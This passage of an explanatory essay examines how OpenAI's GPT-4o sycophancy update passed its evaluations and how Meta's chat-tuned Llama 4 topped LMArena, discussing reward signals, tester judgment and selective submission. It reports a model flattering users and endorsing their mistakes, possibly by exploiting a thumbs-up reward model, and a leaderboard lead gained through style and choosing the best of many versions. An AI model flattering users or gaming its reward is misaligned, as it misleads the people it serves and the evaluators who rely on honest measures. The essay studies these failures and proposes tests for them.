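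OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the model's standard evaluations generally looked good and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial. Koretz's researchers avoided this problem by using a second test.

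The testers had a written standard in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process also included no evaluation for sycophancy. Frame-of-reference training would have given testers a definition of sycophancy and examples of mild and serious cases. They might then have reported a specific problem, which would have been harder to overrule than a feeling.

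That is speculation, and the case is weaker evidence for expert judgment than it first appears, because OpenAI published this account after the release went wrong. We don't know how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they did so before most releases, their warning was weak evidence of a problem with this one.

The role of the thumbs-up data is also uncertain. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and says each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. That explanation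 fits the pattern of optimization amplifying a shared bias, but Lambert inferred it from OpenAI's description.

To find the cause, OpenAI could have trained the same update with and without the clicks, then compared how often each version endorsed users' mistakes. Its account doesn't report such a test.

### Llama 4 and public votes

Chatbot Arena, which had become part of a company called LMArena by 2025, is a website where the public votes between two models' answers. The votes determine each model's rank, and a high rank is good publicity. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. It did very well, but Meta released a different version for download.

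LMArena said soon afterwards that its early analysis showed style and tone were an important factor in the result. Voters may have preferred a friendly, elaborate answer even when it was no more accurate. They may also have had good reason to, since many people find a clear and pleasant answer more useful. The votes can't distinguish these explanations because voters don't have to say why they chose an answer.

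Selective submission is another problem. Lambert points to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by Cohere Labs on how companies could take advantage of LMArena's rules. It reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

Testing many versions and publishing the best is a form of best-of-N, with the public as the raters. If 27 versions are equally good and random error in their ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version will on average be rated about 20 points above its true level. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so luck alone can't explain a large jump in the ranking. New votes would remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from a style most voters overrate.

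To investigate that advantage, a developer could rewrite both versions' answers in the same plain style and ask voters to choose again. Trained evaluators could separately check which answers were correct. If the experimental version lost its lead in the votes and was no more accurate, its style would probably explain the original lead.
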